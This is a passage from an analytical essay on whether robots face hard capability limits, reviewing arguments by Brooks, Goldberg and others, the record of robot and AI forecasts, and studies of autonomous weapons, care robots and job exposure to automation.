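Rajabi's evidence consists of tasks that current robots would struggle to do. Tesla's Optimus can fold a T-shirt, but it depends on vision to plan each small movement, and Rajabi expects it would fail to fold a crumpled shirt on a messy bed. Boston Dynamics' Atlas could not walk confidently over a mossy rock, because its feet can't feel the surface and adapt to it. These are plausible judgements about particular machines, but they are not measured failure rates.

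In the passages Mind Matters quotes in its report on the argument, Rajabi criticises the way companies design robots and recommends another way. On Rajabi's own account, then, these limits are technology-specific, and the passages don't support the report's headline, which describes the limits as a "hard ceiling".

One reply is that better control can make a robot built from motors and metal much more capable. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) describes how engineers now train neural networks to coordinate the whole body through many simulated runs. Earlier controllers treated a leg as an upside-down pendulum. New actuators, developed for the Cheetah robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped make this approach work.

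Races held since Rajabi wrote show that conventional robots had a lot of room to improve. They also support part of his case, because Honor's team changed the body as well as the software. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the team, described legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. BP2, the four-legged robot whose heavy legs pass energy to one another, is an even better example of mechanics reducing what the controller has to do. But a road race doesn't test a robot on mossy rocks or in a thicket, so Rajabi could still be right about rough ground.

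### Touch

A month later, Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticized the plan to teach robots manual skill from videos of people at work. Videos show where the fingers go but don't record touch, and the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

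The experiment shows that touch matters, but she did light the match, so the task does not require sensation in the fingertips. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. A robot with only cameras receives much less information.

Brooks's main argument is that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language because engineers put the raw signals into a useful form before training models on enormous datasets. They could do so because people had long ago invented ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so Brooks concludes that companies which collect only video are collecting the wrong data.

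Even if this is correct, it only limits one way of training robots. Brooks himself points to a device from MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, so that the robot hand copies the wearer's fingers while its sensors record touch. Deccan Herald reports that other researchers propose adding touch sensors to robots, though it isn't clear that this will be cheap enough. Nothing in physics or mathematics prevents a machine from having 17,000 sensors in its hand.

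Brooks's older writing shows how better training can shift such limits even when the standard robot hand barely changes. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), he wrote that robots had made very little progress with floppy materials such as fabric. He also noted that a gripper his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as one from 1977, with two parallel fingers that slide together. By 2025 he was quoting, with approval, the roboticist Benjie Holson's observation that learning from demonstrations had let robots fold towels. Holson added that folding needs only a simple pinching hand.

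A robot that can fold towels is still far less dexterous than a person. Holson has proposed 15 tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. These tests measure progress better than videos that companies choose, because Holson set the tasks in advance.

Pras Velagapudi of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics objects that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. GEN-1's 99% average on its three tasks, reported after Brooks's essay, supports this for some kinds of work, but it doesn't refute Brooks on dexterity, because folding a box is much easier than finding a key in a pocket by feel.

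### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg claims that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest dataset of people operating robots remotely held about one year of experience, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take 100,000 years.

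Other sources of data also have problems. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, which may help explain why robots learned to run so quickly. It works badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre in the simulated contact can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Success at simulated housework may therefore not carry over to a real kitchen.

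Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he asks when this will happen and doesn't present the gap as a ceiling. He proposes combining learning with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then learning from the data they collect at work. Ambi's machines started by sorting packages and later moved on to stacking them. Other roboticists disagree about how much to rely on data or on engineering, according to The Robot Report.

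The figure of 100,000 years depends on data collection staying at its 2025 rate, but collection has already sped up. Generalist had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, or about 31 years, and five months later it had half a million hours behind GEN-1, or about 57 years. If it kept adding data at that rate, it would still take about 1,600 years to reach 100,000. If its total instead doubled every year, it would take about 11, but nobody knows how long such growth can last. Most of Generalist's data also come from devices that people wear, so they are not quite the kind Goldberg was counting.

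Robots may not need 100,000 years of data. Broad earlier training and more varied surroundings can both reduce the amount they need, as GEN-1 and the experiment by Lin and colleagues showed. The agents that wrote their own programs for simulated housework used a model's general knowledge and a modest amount of practice. The data gap therefore limits one way of training robots, and that limit is partly economic, since companies can buy more data if they expect to earn the money back from the robots.

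## How forecasts and claimed limits turned out

It will take years to find out whether Goldberg is right about robot data, or Brooks about touch. But people have been forecasting the progress of intelligent machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Some optimists expected far more than happened, and some sceptics far less.

### Robots that came late

The researchers who gave AI its name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College told their funder to expect "a significant advance" from ten people working for two months, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's forecast from the 1970s that within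 three to eight years there would be a machine with average human intelligence, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Simon's and Minsky's deadlines passed decades ago, and no machine yet does everything that either man described.

Moravec's forecast is more informative, because he forecast computing power separately from what robots would do with it. In a 1999 version of the Scientific American article, he wrote that by 2010 robots as big as people, with lizard-like minds running at 5 billion instructions a second, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Later generations would match a mouse and then a monkey, and a robot with human intellect would follow by 2040.

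Computers became fast enough by the date Moravec had forecast. By his own later figure, a home computer in 2008 performed about 10 billion instructions a second, twice what his lizard-level robot needed. Small robot vacuum cleaners also reached the market, much as he had imagined them. But no person-sized robot was doing general housework in 2010, and the ones on offer in 2026 still need human help. Either Moravec underestimated how much computation chores require, or computation was not the main obstacle.

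Forecasts about cars failed in a similar way. An article from Harvard reproduces a 2015 forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Far fewer cars could drive without a person in 2020, although the forecast might count as a success if it included cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Tesla promised a million robotaxis for 2020, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Brooks both doubted. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that in mid-2026 Tesla's "driverless" taxis still had a person on board or in a car close behind.

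A forecast about jobs can fail even when the machines improve as expected. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any person, and that radiology would cease to be a profession. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes Hinton explaining that hospitals did more scans as they became cheaper to read, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. Hinton says around a hundred scan-reading systems have federal approval in the United States. The fact that radiologists still have jobs is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling on what machines can do.

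### The bet on self-driving cars

On 8 November 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee bet the economics writer Ryan Avent $500 about self-driving cars. Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms. Avent would win if, on his daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three to four hours later. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, not a prototype or part of a limited trial, and nobody could help guide it from inside or remotely.

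The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. The episode with Avent on Lee and Ball's podcast, *AI Summer*, describes Lee as right for the wrong reasons. In 2010, Lee had expected lawsuits and timid regulators to cause much of the delay. He thought 16 years might be enough to overcome the technical problems or the legal ones, but not both, because the legal debate would start only once the cars were nearly as safe as human drivers. Logistics and a long series of rare, awkward situations slowed Waymo more than lawsuits and regulators did.

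Lee's general outlook was less accurate than his bet. In the same post, he doubted that consumers would be able to get self-driving cars before the 2030s, but by 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis in five major American cities. If the bet had been about a taxi ride across San Francisco, Avent would probably have won, even though both men's views of the technology would have been the same. The result of a single bet is therefore a poor measure of who understood the technology better.

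Waymo's history also shows how long a machine can exist before many people use it. In autumn 2015, less than five years after the bet, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in one of Google's cars, with no test driver or police escort. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls this the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. Waymo then took about ten years to reach five cities.

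Rare problems matter much more to a fleet than to a demonstration. Suppose a car needs help on one trip in a thousand. A demonstration will almost always go well, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day will need help 20 times a day. The company needs staff to answer those calls, and many may come at once. That happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

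Another bet on self-driving cars is still open. In codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood bets John Carmack $10,000 for charity that "level 5" cars will not be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. A level 5 car does all the driving in all conditions short of a disaster. Atwood could win even if Waymo operated in every large city, as long as its cars still stopped for heavy snow.

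### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought they were too pessimistic. In January 2026 Brooks concluded that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In mid-2026 he scored seven more, some of them before their dates, which left 19 open. These are some of the predictions, with his assessment:

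| Event | Not before | Brooks's assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Safe: Waymo aims to serve ten in 2026 |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Safe: no solid demonstration of even one task |
| Robot that carries packages from a van into a house | 2028 | Safe: no plausible demonstration |
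| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Not yet achieved |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Safe: less than 8.5% in 2025 |

Few forecasters check their own work so openly, but the format favours a sceptic. Of the 18 predictions about cars, 17 give only an earliest date or say that the event won't happen in Brooks's lifetime. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens too early. If home robots arrive in 2090, "not before 2030" will still count as correct. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that these things did not come quickly, but not of how well Brooks can predict when they will come.

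Brooks also judges his own predictions. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service already looks much like that, but Brooks does not count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff send the cars instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Yet for his prediction about 50 cities, he decided that services with remote helpers would count. Under that rule, the 2032 prediction looks too pessimistic.

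The growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. The rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calculates that this is growth of 38% a year for eight years, which is very fast for such complex hardware. The Falcon 9 is a counterexample to the idea that physical machines always spread slowly.

Brooks predicts that, up to 2036, the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared to that of human hands. People could disagree about what counts as "pathetic", but Holson's 15 tests would make the prediction much easier to score.

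### Forecasts of slow progress

In March 2014, Winfield claimed that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2029, which is still about two years away. The claim has held so far, if "smarter" covers everything he meant by intelligence, including social and emotional skills and those that depend on having a body. But one of his reasons has weakened. Writing for Robohub, he called the ability to learn something and apply it to completely different problems an elusive goal for AI, and language models now do a good deal of this. He also compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is necessary but can't be used without a design. That comparison still seems apt for robots that do housework.

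*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders in 2023, reaches its exact figure of 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities. Five are for things that people must achieve:

- inventing the algorithms (60%)
- finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%)
- running it for less than $25 an hour (16%)
- building cheap, capable robots in large numbers (60%)
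- producing enough chips and electricity (46%)

These multiply to about 1%. The other five are the probabilities of avoiding delays from regulation, caution, war, pandemics and depressions, and they multiply to 38%.

Nobody can score the whole forecast before 2043, but we can check some of the assumptions behind the 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to become at most about 100 times more efficient in 15 years, or 36% a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, it would be about 400 times higher after 15 years. Their estimate looks slightly too low so far, but two years of faster growth don't refute a 15-year forecast.

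Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of how much computation AI needs matters far more. They put the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that general AI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu's best guess for the brain, 10¹⁵, is below that range. One H100 can match it, and at 2023 prices the chip and its electricity cost about 75 cents an hour, spread over five years. If AI needs only that much computation, running costs are not the obstacle that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought. Their 60% estimate for robots and their doubts about how AI will learn skills that take people years of practice would then matter more.

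Forecasts of slow progress in mathematics failed much sooner. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Todd, who took short timelines seriously, had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

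### How groups of forecasters did

A collection of forecasts is better evidence than individual ones if someone gathers it before knowing which came true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined forecasts that various authors published in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten experienced military technologists judged how far each had come true, and the average accuracy was 76%. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, adds that 89% of the forecasts at least pointed in a promising direction where researchers had made significant progress.

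The forecasts did better than the usual jokes about futurologists suggest. But some were modest, such as one that some tank ammunition would be laser-guided, and the published average doesn't show how well an uninformed guesser would have done. The scoring also didn't count excessive caution as an error. A technology forecast for 2020 that arrived in 2005 was scored as a success, so forecasters lost marks mainly for expecting too much.

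Surveys of AI researchers are much less stable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. They note that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates is hard to explain by slow adoption alone. Changing the wording of a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose long-range estimates deserve trust.

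Short-term forecasts can be checked sooner. Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including those from LEAP, a panel he joined in August 2025, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
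| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found extreme, did well. Events moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it described.

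Not all forecasts were too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents' forecasts were too low on the other two tests, but by much less than those of Todd's panel. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI scored 72.6%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

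Most forecasters on Todd's panel also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania writes that people often combine the prediction that AI would improve very quickly, which has been right, with the prediction that it would transform the world, which has not yet come true. In the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the panel nonetheless raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

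### Do robots follow the same pattern?

Todd's measures cover mathematics, programming, revenue and office work. None of them involves a physical robot, so his results don't show that people are underestimating robots too.

The older evidence points the other way. In Kott and Perconti's collection, forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, were 87% accurate on average, while those about physical technology, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, were 65% accurate, a statistically significant difference. The scoring mainly penalised lateness, so the physical technology probably arrived later than forecast. Kott cites Future Combat Systems, an American army programme that failed partly because the technology it needed was decades away. Moravec's lizard robots and Tesla's taxis were also late, and even Brooks, a sceptic, found that his own predictions had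 mostly been too optimistic.

These forecasts come from a different period from Todd's, however, so timing may explain part of the contrast. AI software also fell short of forecasts such as Simon's and Minsky's for decades before it began to exceed expectations. Robots may now be at a similar turning point, and a humanoid robot beating the human half-marathon record is the kind of result one would expect if they were. But running is only one skill, and nobody has yet repeated Todd's work on software for housework or factory robots. Until somebody does, the best guess is that forecasters still tend to be too optimistic about robots that handle objects among people, but this is less certain than the record up to 2020 alone would suggest.

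### The limits that language models passed

From about 2018 to 2021, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini regarded language models as toys and thought that a system trained to predict the next word could never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. By March 2025 he was using them constantly in his work, and he explained why he no longer trusted claims that they had obvious limits.

Carlini starts with a comparison that sceptics like. Somebody who wants to reach the Moon can build ever taller towers, and then a hot-air balloon, and get closer each time without ever having a chance of arriving. Perhaps language models are like the balloon. But physics explains why a balloon can't leave the atmosphere, and Carlini knows of no such law for language models. Instead, people propose a line that the models supposedly can't cross, and propose another when the models cross it. He lists four:

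| Claimed limit | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| They can't learn from a few examples | OpenAI's o3 solved visual puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great cost |
| They can't do better than their training data | Models trained on weak players' chess games played better than any game they had seen |
| They can reason through only a fixed number of steps | Models that write out their reasoning can take many more steps |
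| They can't produce new knowledge | Carlini had no clear counterexample in 2025 |

Carlini thought the last of these might be a barrier models would not cross, although he found it hard to define. By any ordinary definition, models crossed it with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

Signs of a plateau have also misled people. When Carlini wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had just scored only slightly higher than GPT-4 on most tests, and he took seriously the possibility that progress was running out. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons a year later also wrongly suggested a plateau.

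But Carlini still believed that something fundamental would stop exponential growth, though he admitted he had no idea what. He also gave the American space program as an example of a plateau that had nothing to do with physics. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about 40-fold in the seven years after 1958, and people walked on the Moon in 1969. The share soon halved, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, though someone extrapolating from the earlier progress might have expected a base on Mars. AI companies have also relied on rapidly growing budgets, so their progress could slow because investors lose patience, even if the method still works.

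His argument is therefore strongest against people who are certain they know where language models will stop. It applies to robots only when the claimed limit rests on the same kind of reasoning. The claim that robots can't fold towels was of this kind, and robots later folded them. The claim that a robot can't work for a week on one small battery is like the balloon example, because physics explains the limit.

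### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Famous predictions are not a fair sample, because writers collect them for being funny. Kott mentions two favourites: Thomas Watson of IBM, who "is said to have predicted" in 1943 a world market for maybe five computers, and Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 expected intercontinental missiles to be impossible for many years. Watson may never have made his prediction. Bush's is hard to score, because the Soviet Union successfully tested such a missile in 1957, and it is unclear whether 12 years counts as "many".

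Selection can greatly distort the record. Suppose people propose 100 limits and machines break 30 of them. If writers remember a third of the broken limits (10) but only one in twenty of the 70 that held (three or four), about three-quarters of the remembered limits will be broken ones, although most of the original claims were correct. Collections of predictions that Moore's law would end have this problem, and so do collections of overoptimistic forecasts about robots.

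Vague claims cause a different problem, because nobody can show that they are wrong. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a study that accepted a forecast only if it named a technology, an event and a time frame and was clear enough to compare with later evidence. "Robotics will become more important" fails this test, while a forecast that driverless ground vehicles will perform a particular military supply task by a given year passes. Even a forecast with a date may be hard to score. Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves under set conditions would not be commercial, or nearly so, by 2021, and he counts this prediction as a success. But Waymo was by then selling driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area, so the score depends on how large a business must be to count as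 commercial.

Several forecasts can also miss for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and probably increased revenue. The five misses in his table are therefore closer to one surprise measured several times than to five independent surprises, so they are weaker evidence about the next 18 months than they appear.

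Finally, we should expect to see a series of claimed limits broken whether or not there is a ceiling. A high jumper who clears 1.80, 1.90 and then 2.00 metres disproves three claims that people can't jump that high. Yet the men's world record has been 2.45 metres since 1993, and those earlier successes are no reason to expect a jump of 4 metres. Every claimed limit below the true one eventually fails, and we can't tell from the failures how far away the true one is.

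Failed predictions count against a new claim if it has the same basis. The claim that robots will never tie shoelaces because none has done so yet relies on a method with a poor record. That record doesn't count against a limit derived from a battery's energy or a mathematical proof, and critics of such a limit have to find the mistake in the derivation. For claims with no such basis, Carlini suggests that people name in advance the result that would change their minds. A sceptic about robot hands could choose one of Holson's tests and say how often a robot would have to pass it.

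## Studies that judge robots by current technology

People who study today's robots reach three kinds of conclusion, often within a single paragraph: that robots cannot do a task now, that they will never do it, or that they should not do it even if they can. Progress can overturn the first kind at any time. The second requires evidence of a principled ceiling on capability. The third usually rests on values, the law or how people will use the machine, so a better robot may leave it unchanged or even strengthen it.

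### Telling civilians from combatants

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on weapons that would choose and attack targets without human intervention. The group accepted that such weapons did not exist yet, but pointed to precursors already in use. A ban in advance makes most sense if machines will be able to attack on their own before they can tell whom they may attack. General progress in technology does not remove this worry, because the danger comes from some abilities improving sooner than others.

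Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that robots lack three things they need to tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors can detect a human but reveal little else, and British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they can turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense to interpret what happens on a battlefield.

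The point about sensors concerns what robots cannot do now. Sharkey himself thought that robots might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years.

The point about definitions resembles Dreyfus's argument about skill that nobody can write down, and it has the same weakness, since neural networks learn from examples. But somebody has to label the examples correctly. Lawyers may disagree about whether a farmer who carries messages for fighters is a lawful target at that moment, and more data won't settle that disagreement.

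Sharkey comes close to saying that robots will never have common sense. He suspects that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", but he gives no proof, and soldiers can discriminate at that level, so the task is possible for at least some physical systems. In a footnote he accepts that some unforeseen event could change his mind. His considered view is that "at this point we cannot rely on machines ever having" this ability, which, despite the word "ever", is a claim about the evidence in 2012.

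Sharkey's other arguments would still apply to a robot that could see perfectly. Software already helped commanders choose the munition that would do the least harm to bystanders. It is harder to decide whether the military advantage justifies any deaths at all, and Sharkey wants accountable people to make that decision. If a robot kills the wrong person, the blame could fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who deployed it. More accurate robots would make such mistakes less often, but it would still be unclear who was responsible for them.

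The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagrees with much of this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he replies that a human must always bear responsibility, as with other weapons. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he expects them "not soon and not easily". He adds that if calling a machine impossible made it so, there would be no supersonic aircraft, submarines or self-driving cars. In an article reposted by Innovation Toronto, he opposes a ban on research until someone can show "some kind of fundamental limitation".

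It is fair to ask anyone who says "never" to prove a fundamental limitation, although Arkin's list of successes is selective. But that demand doesn't apply to the other two kinds of conclusion. Nobody needs such proof to keep an unreliable weapon out of use, and Arkin agrees that existing law forbids using these weapons until they can distinguish targets adequately. He even supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

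Arkin and Sharkey disagree more about how long a prohibition should last than about the machines of their day. A moratorium can end when robots pass a test, but a permanent ban needs a reason that will still hold as robots improve, and Sharkey offers accountability as one. He also fears that arming an autonomous robot will be simple once the other parts exist, and that a state losing a war would then use it even if it wasn't ready. Human Rights Watch (2016) answered 16 of the critics' main contentions and still called for a binding ban in advance.

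Arkin's standard, that robots do better than human soldiers, is a sensible threshold, but it doesn't specify a number. If soldiers wrongly attack a civilian in one encounter in 1,000, a robot would need about 3,000 realistic encounters without such a mistake before its makers could be 95% sure that its error rate was lower.

Umbrello and colleagues set aside whether autonomous weapons could act within the laws of war, and propose encouraging any that could and banning the rest. Because their conclusion is conditional, new technology can't make it out of date, but no government can act on it until someone shows that a weapon meets the condition. They also report the objection that cheap, precise and expendable weapons would make wars easier to start, an objection that gets stronger as the weapons become cheaper or more precise.

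In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a clear example of "should not even if they can". He accepts that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than its critics admit, but argues that doing so still fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. The strongest version of his argument depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer, so a critic of Sparrow should challenge that premise rather than cite better sensors.

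### Robots that care for old people

Newspapers were already presenting robots as carers for old people in the early 2000s, so enough time has passed to check some of what sceptics said about them. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) warned that it would be "perilous" to judge what may be possible solely from existing robots, and looked instead at what each task in a care home requires. This is a good method because the requirements of lifting a frail person change far more slowly than robots do. The paper still had to make some judgements about the robots of 2006, and those have aged differently.

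Much of the evidence for the last column below comes from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI. The rest comes from Brooks's reviews of his own predictions.

| Judgement in 2006 | Kind | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can't reliably get around homes or handle things there | Cannot now | Partly out of date: some robots tidy up and fold laundry in homes they have never seen |
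| Robots are very unlikely to play a significant part in fetching, lifting and bathing in the "near-to-medium future" | Cannot now | Still looks right: no solid demonstration of a robot helping with several such tasks |
| Robots may be able to take over routine cleaning within two decades | Forecast | Half right: robot vacuum cleaners are everywhere, but kitchen cleaning is unreliable |
| A machine that its owner can switch off is unlikely to be a real companion | Close to "never" | Better performance alone can't settle it |
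| Replacing carers would harm residents by reducing human contact | Should not | Better robots make replacement more tempting |

The last argument is the most important. Sparrow and Sparrow report that staff account for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and that older people who live alone spend over 79% of their waking time in isolation. A cleaner may be one of the few people they talk to, and the better a robot cleans, the more reason a manager has to cancel the cleaner's visits. The argument predicts that managers will use robots to cut staff. A rule on minimum staffing could prove that prediction wrong, but improvements in the robots could not.

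Sparrow and Sparrow also object that robot companions comfort people only by deceiving them. This objection depends more on facts about residents than on the technology. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* recounts the case of Ito, a care-home resident with dementia who grew very attached to Paro, a robot seal. Some carers thought the attachment was good for her, and others worried that she was withdrawing from people. The review suggests that Paro may have given her relief from an overwhelming environment. If she enjoyed Paro without mistaking it for an animal, the charge of deception is much weaker.

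The same review describes 18 months of fieldwork in Japan by the ethnographer James Wright, between 2016 and 2020. One of the robots, Hug, lifted people, but staff had to fetch it before each lift, and it was too big for some rooms and corridors. It added to their work, and they lost the joking and gossip that usually went with moving a resident. Wright acknowledges that future robots may do better. Because his account explains why Hug failed, a care home can tell which improvements might change the verdict, such as a smaller machine that is quicker to bring to the bed, and which wouldn't, such as a faster processor.

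### Which jobs are exposed to robots

Economists who study automation seldom claim that machines will never be able to do a particular job. They score each occupation by how much of its work machines could do, and call the result exposure. An influential early example is *The Future of Employment*, which the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne first circulated in 2013. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. A far smaller share of jobs has disappeared, but the estimate concerned what machines could do, so employment figures alone can't refute it.

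Frey and Osborne expected three bottlenecks to protect jobs: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Creative intelligence has weakened as a bottleneck much faster than manipulation has. Gao and Huang (2026) split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small actions and compared their automation scores, which range from 0 to 1. Planning and design averaged 0.499, while physical work with tools averaged 0.054. Judgements from the same study can therefore stay accurate for very different lengths of time if they depend on different technologies.

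Recent indices seem to contradict each other. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks on features such as how much of the skill is tacit and how much data exists to learn from, and found construction, farming and maintenance the least exposed. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (October 2026) ranks construction and farming as the two most exposed groups of occupations, and pile-driver operator as the most exposed occupation.

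Both rankings can be right, because they measure different things. Schaal's scores reflect how hard the work is for AI to learn. The robotics index takes its 16 capabilities from 78 documents about robots, and uses a language model to score how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities. The model is instructed to assume that the robot already has the capability, and to ignore cost and reliability. So although the index starts from documents about robots, it doesn't depend on how good current robots are, and better robots can't overturn it. It also can't predict when a robot might do a particular job, such as operating a pile driver.

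The index also adds up the capabilities as if each were useful alone, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Suppose a job requires a robot to see, grip and climb. A robot that can only see and grip can't do the job, but it still gets two-thirds of the credit in a sum.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is a current-technology analysis in the strict sense, since it asks which physical tasks existing robots can perform. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives a breakdown of the results by setting. Together they show how much depends on the threshold:

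| Threshold | Share of all US work |
|---|---|
| The work is physical | 46% |
| Robots can do it in some setting | 34% |
| Robots can do it outside settings built for them | about 11% |
| Robots can do it more cheaply than people | 0.3% |

Someone could cite the same study to claim that robots can do a third of all work or almost none of it. Hand packing is one of the few jobs where robots already cost less than people, at $45,400 a year against $49,000 for a worker. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, the robots cost between 3.8 and nearly 6 times as much as people. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, explains that welding is so expensive to automate, even though robots can weld, because a complete replacement must also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the work.

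### How long a conclusion lasts

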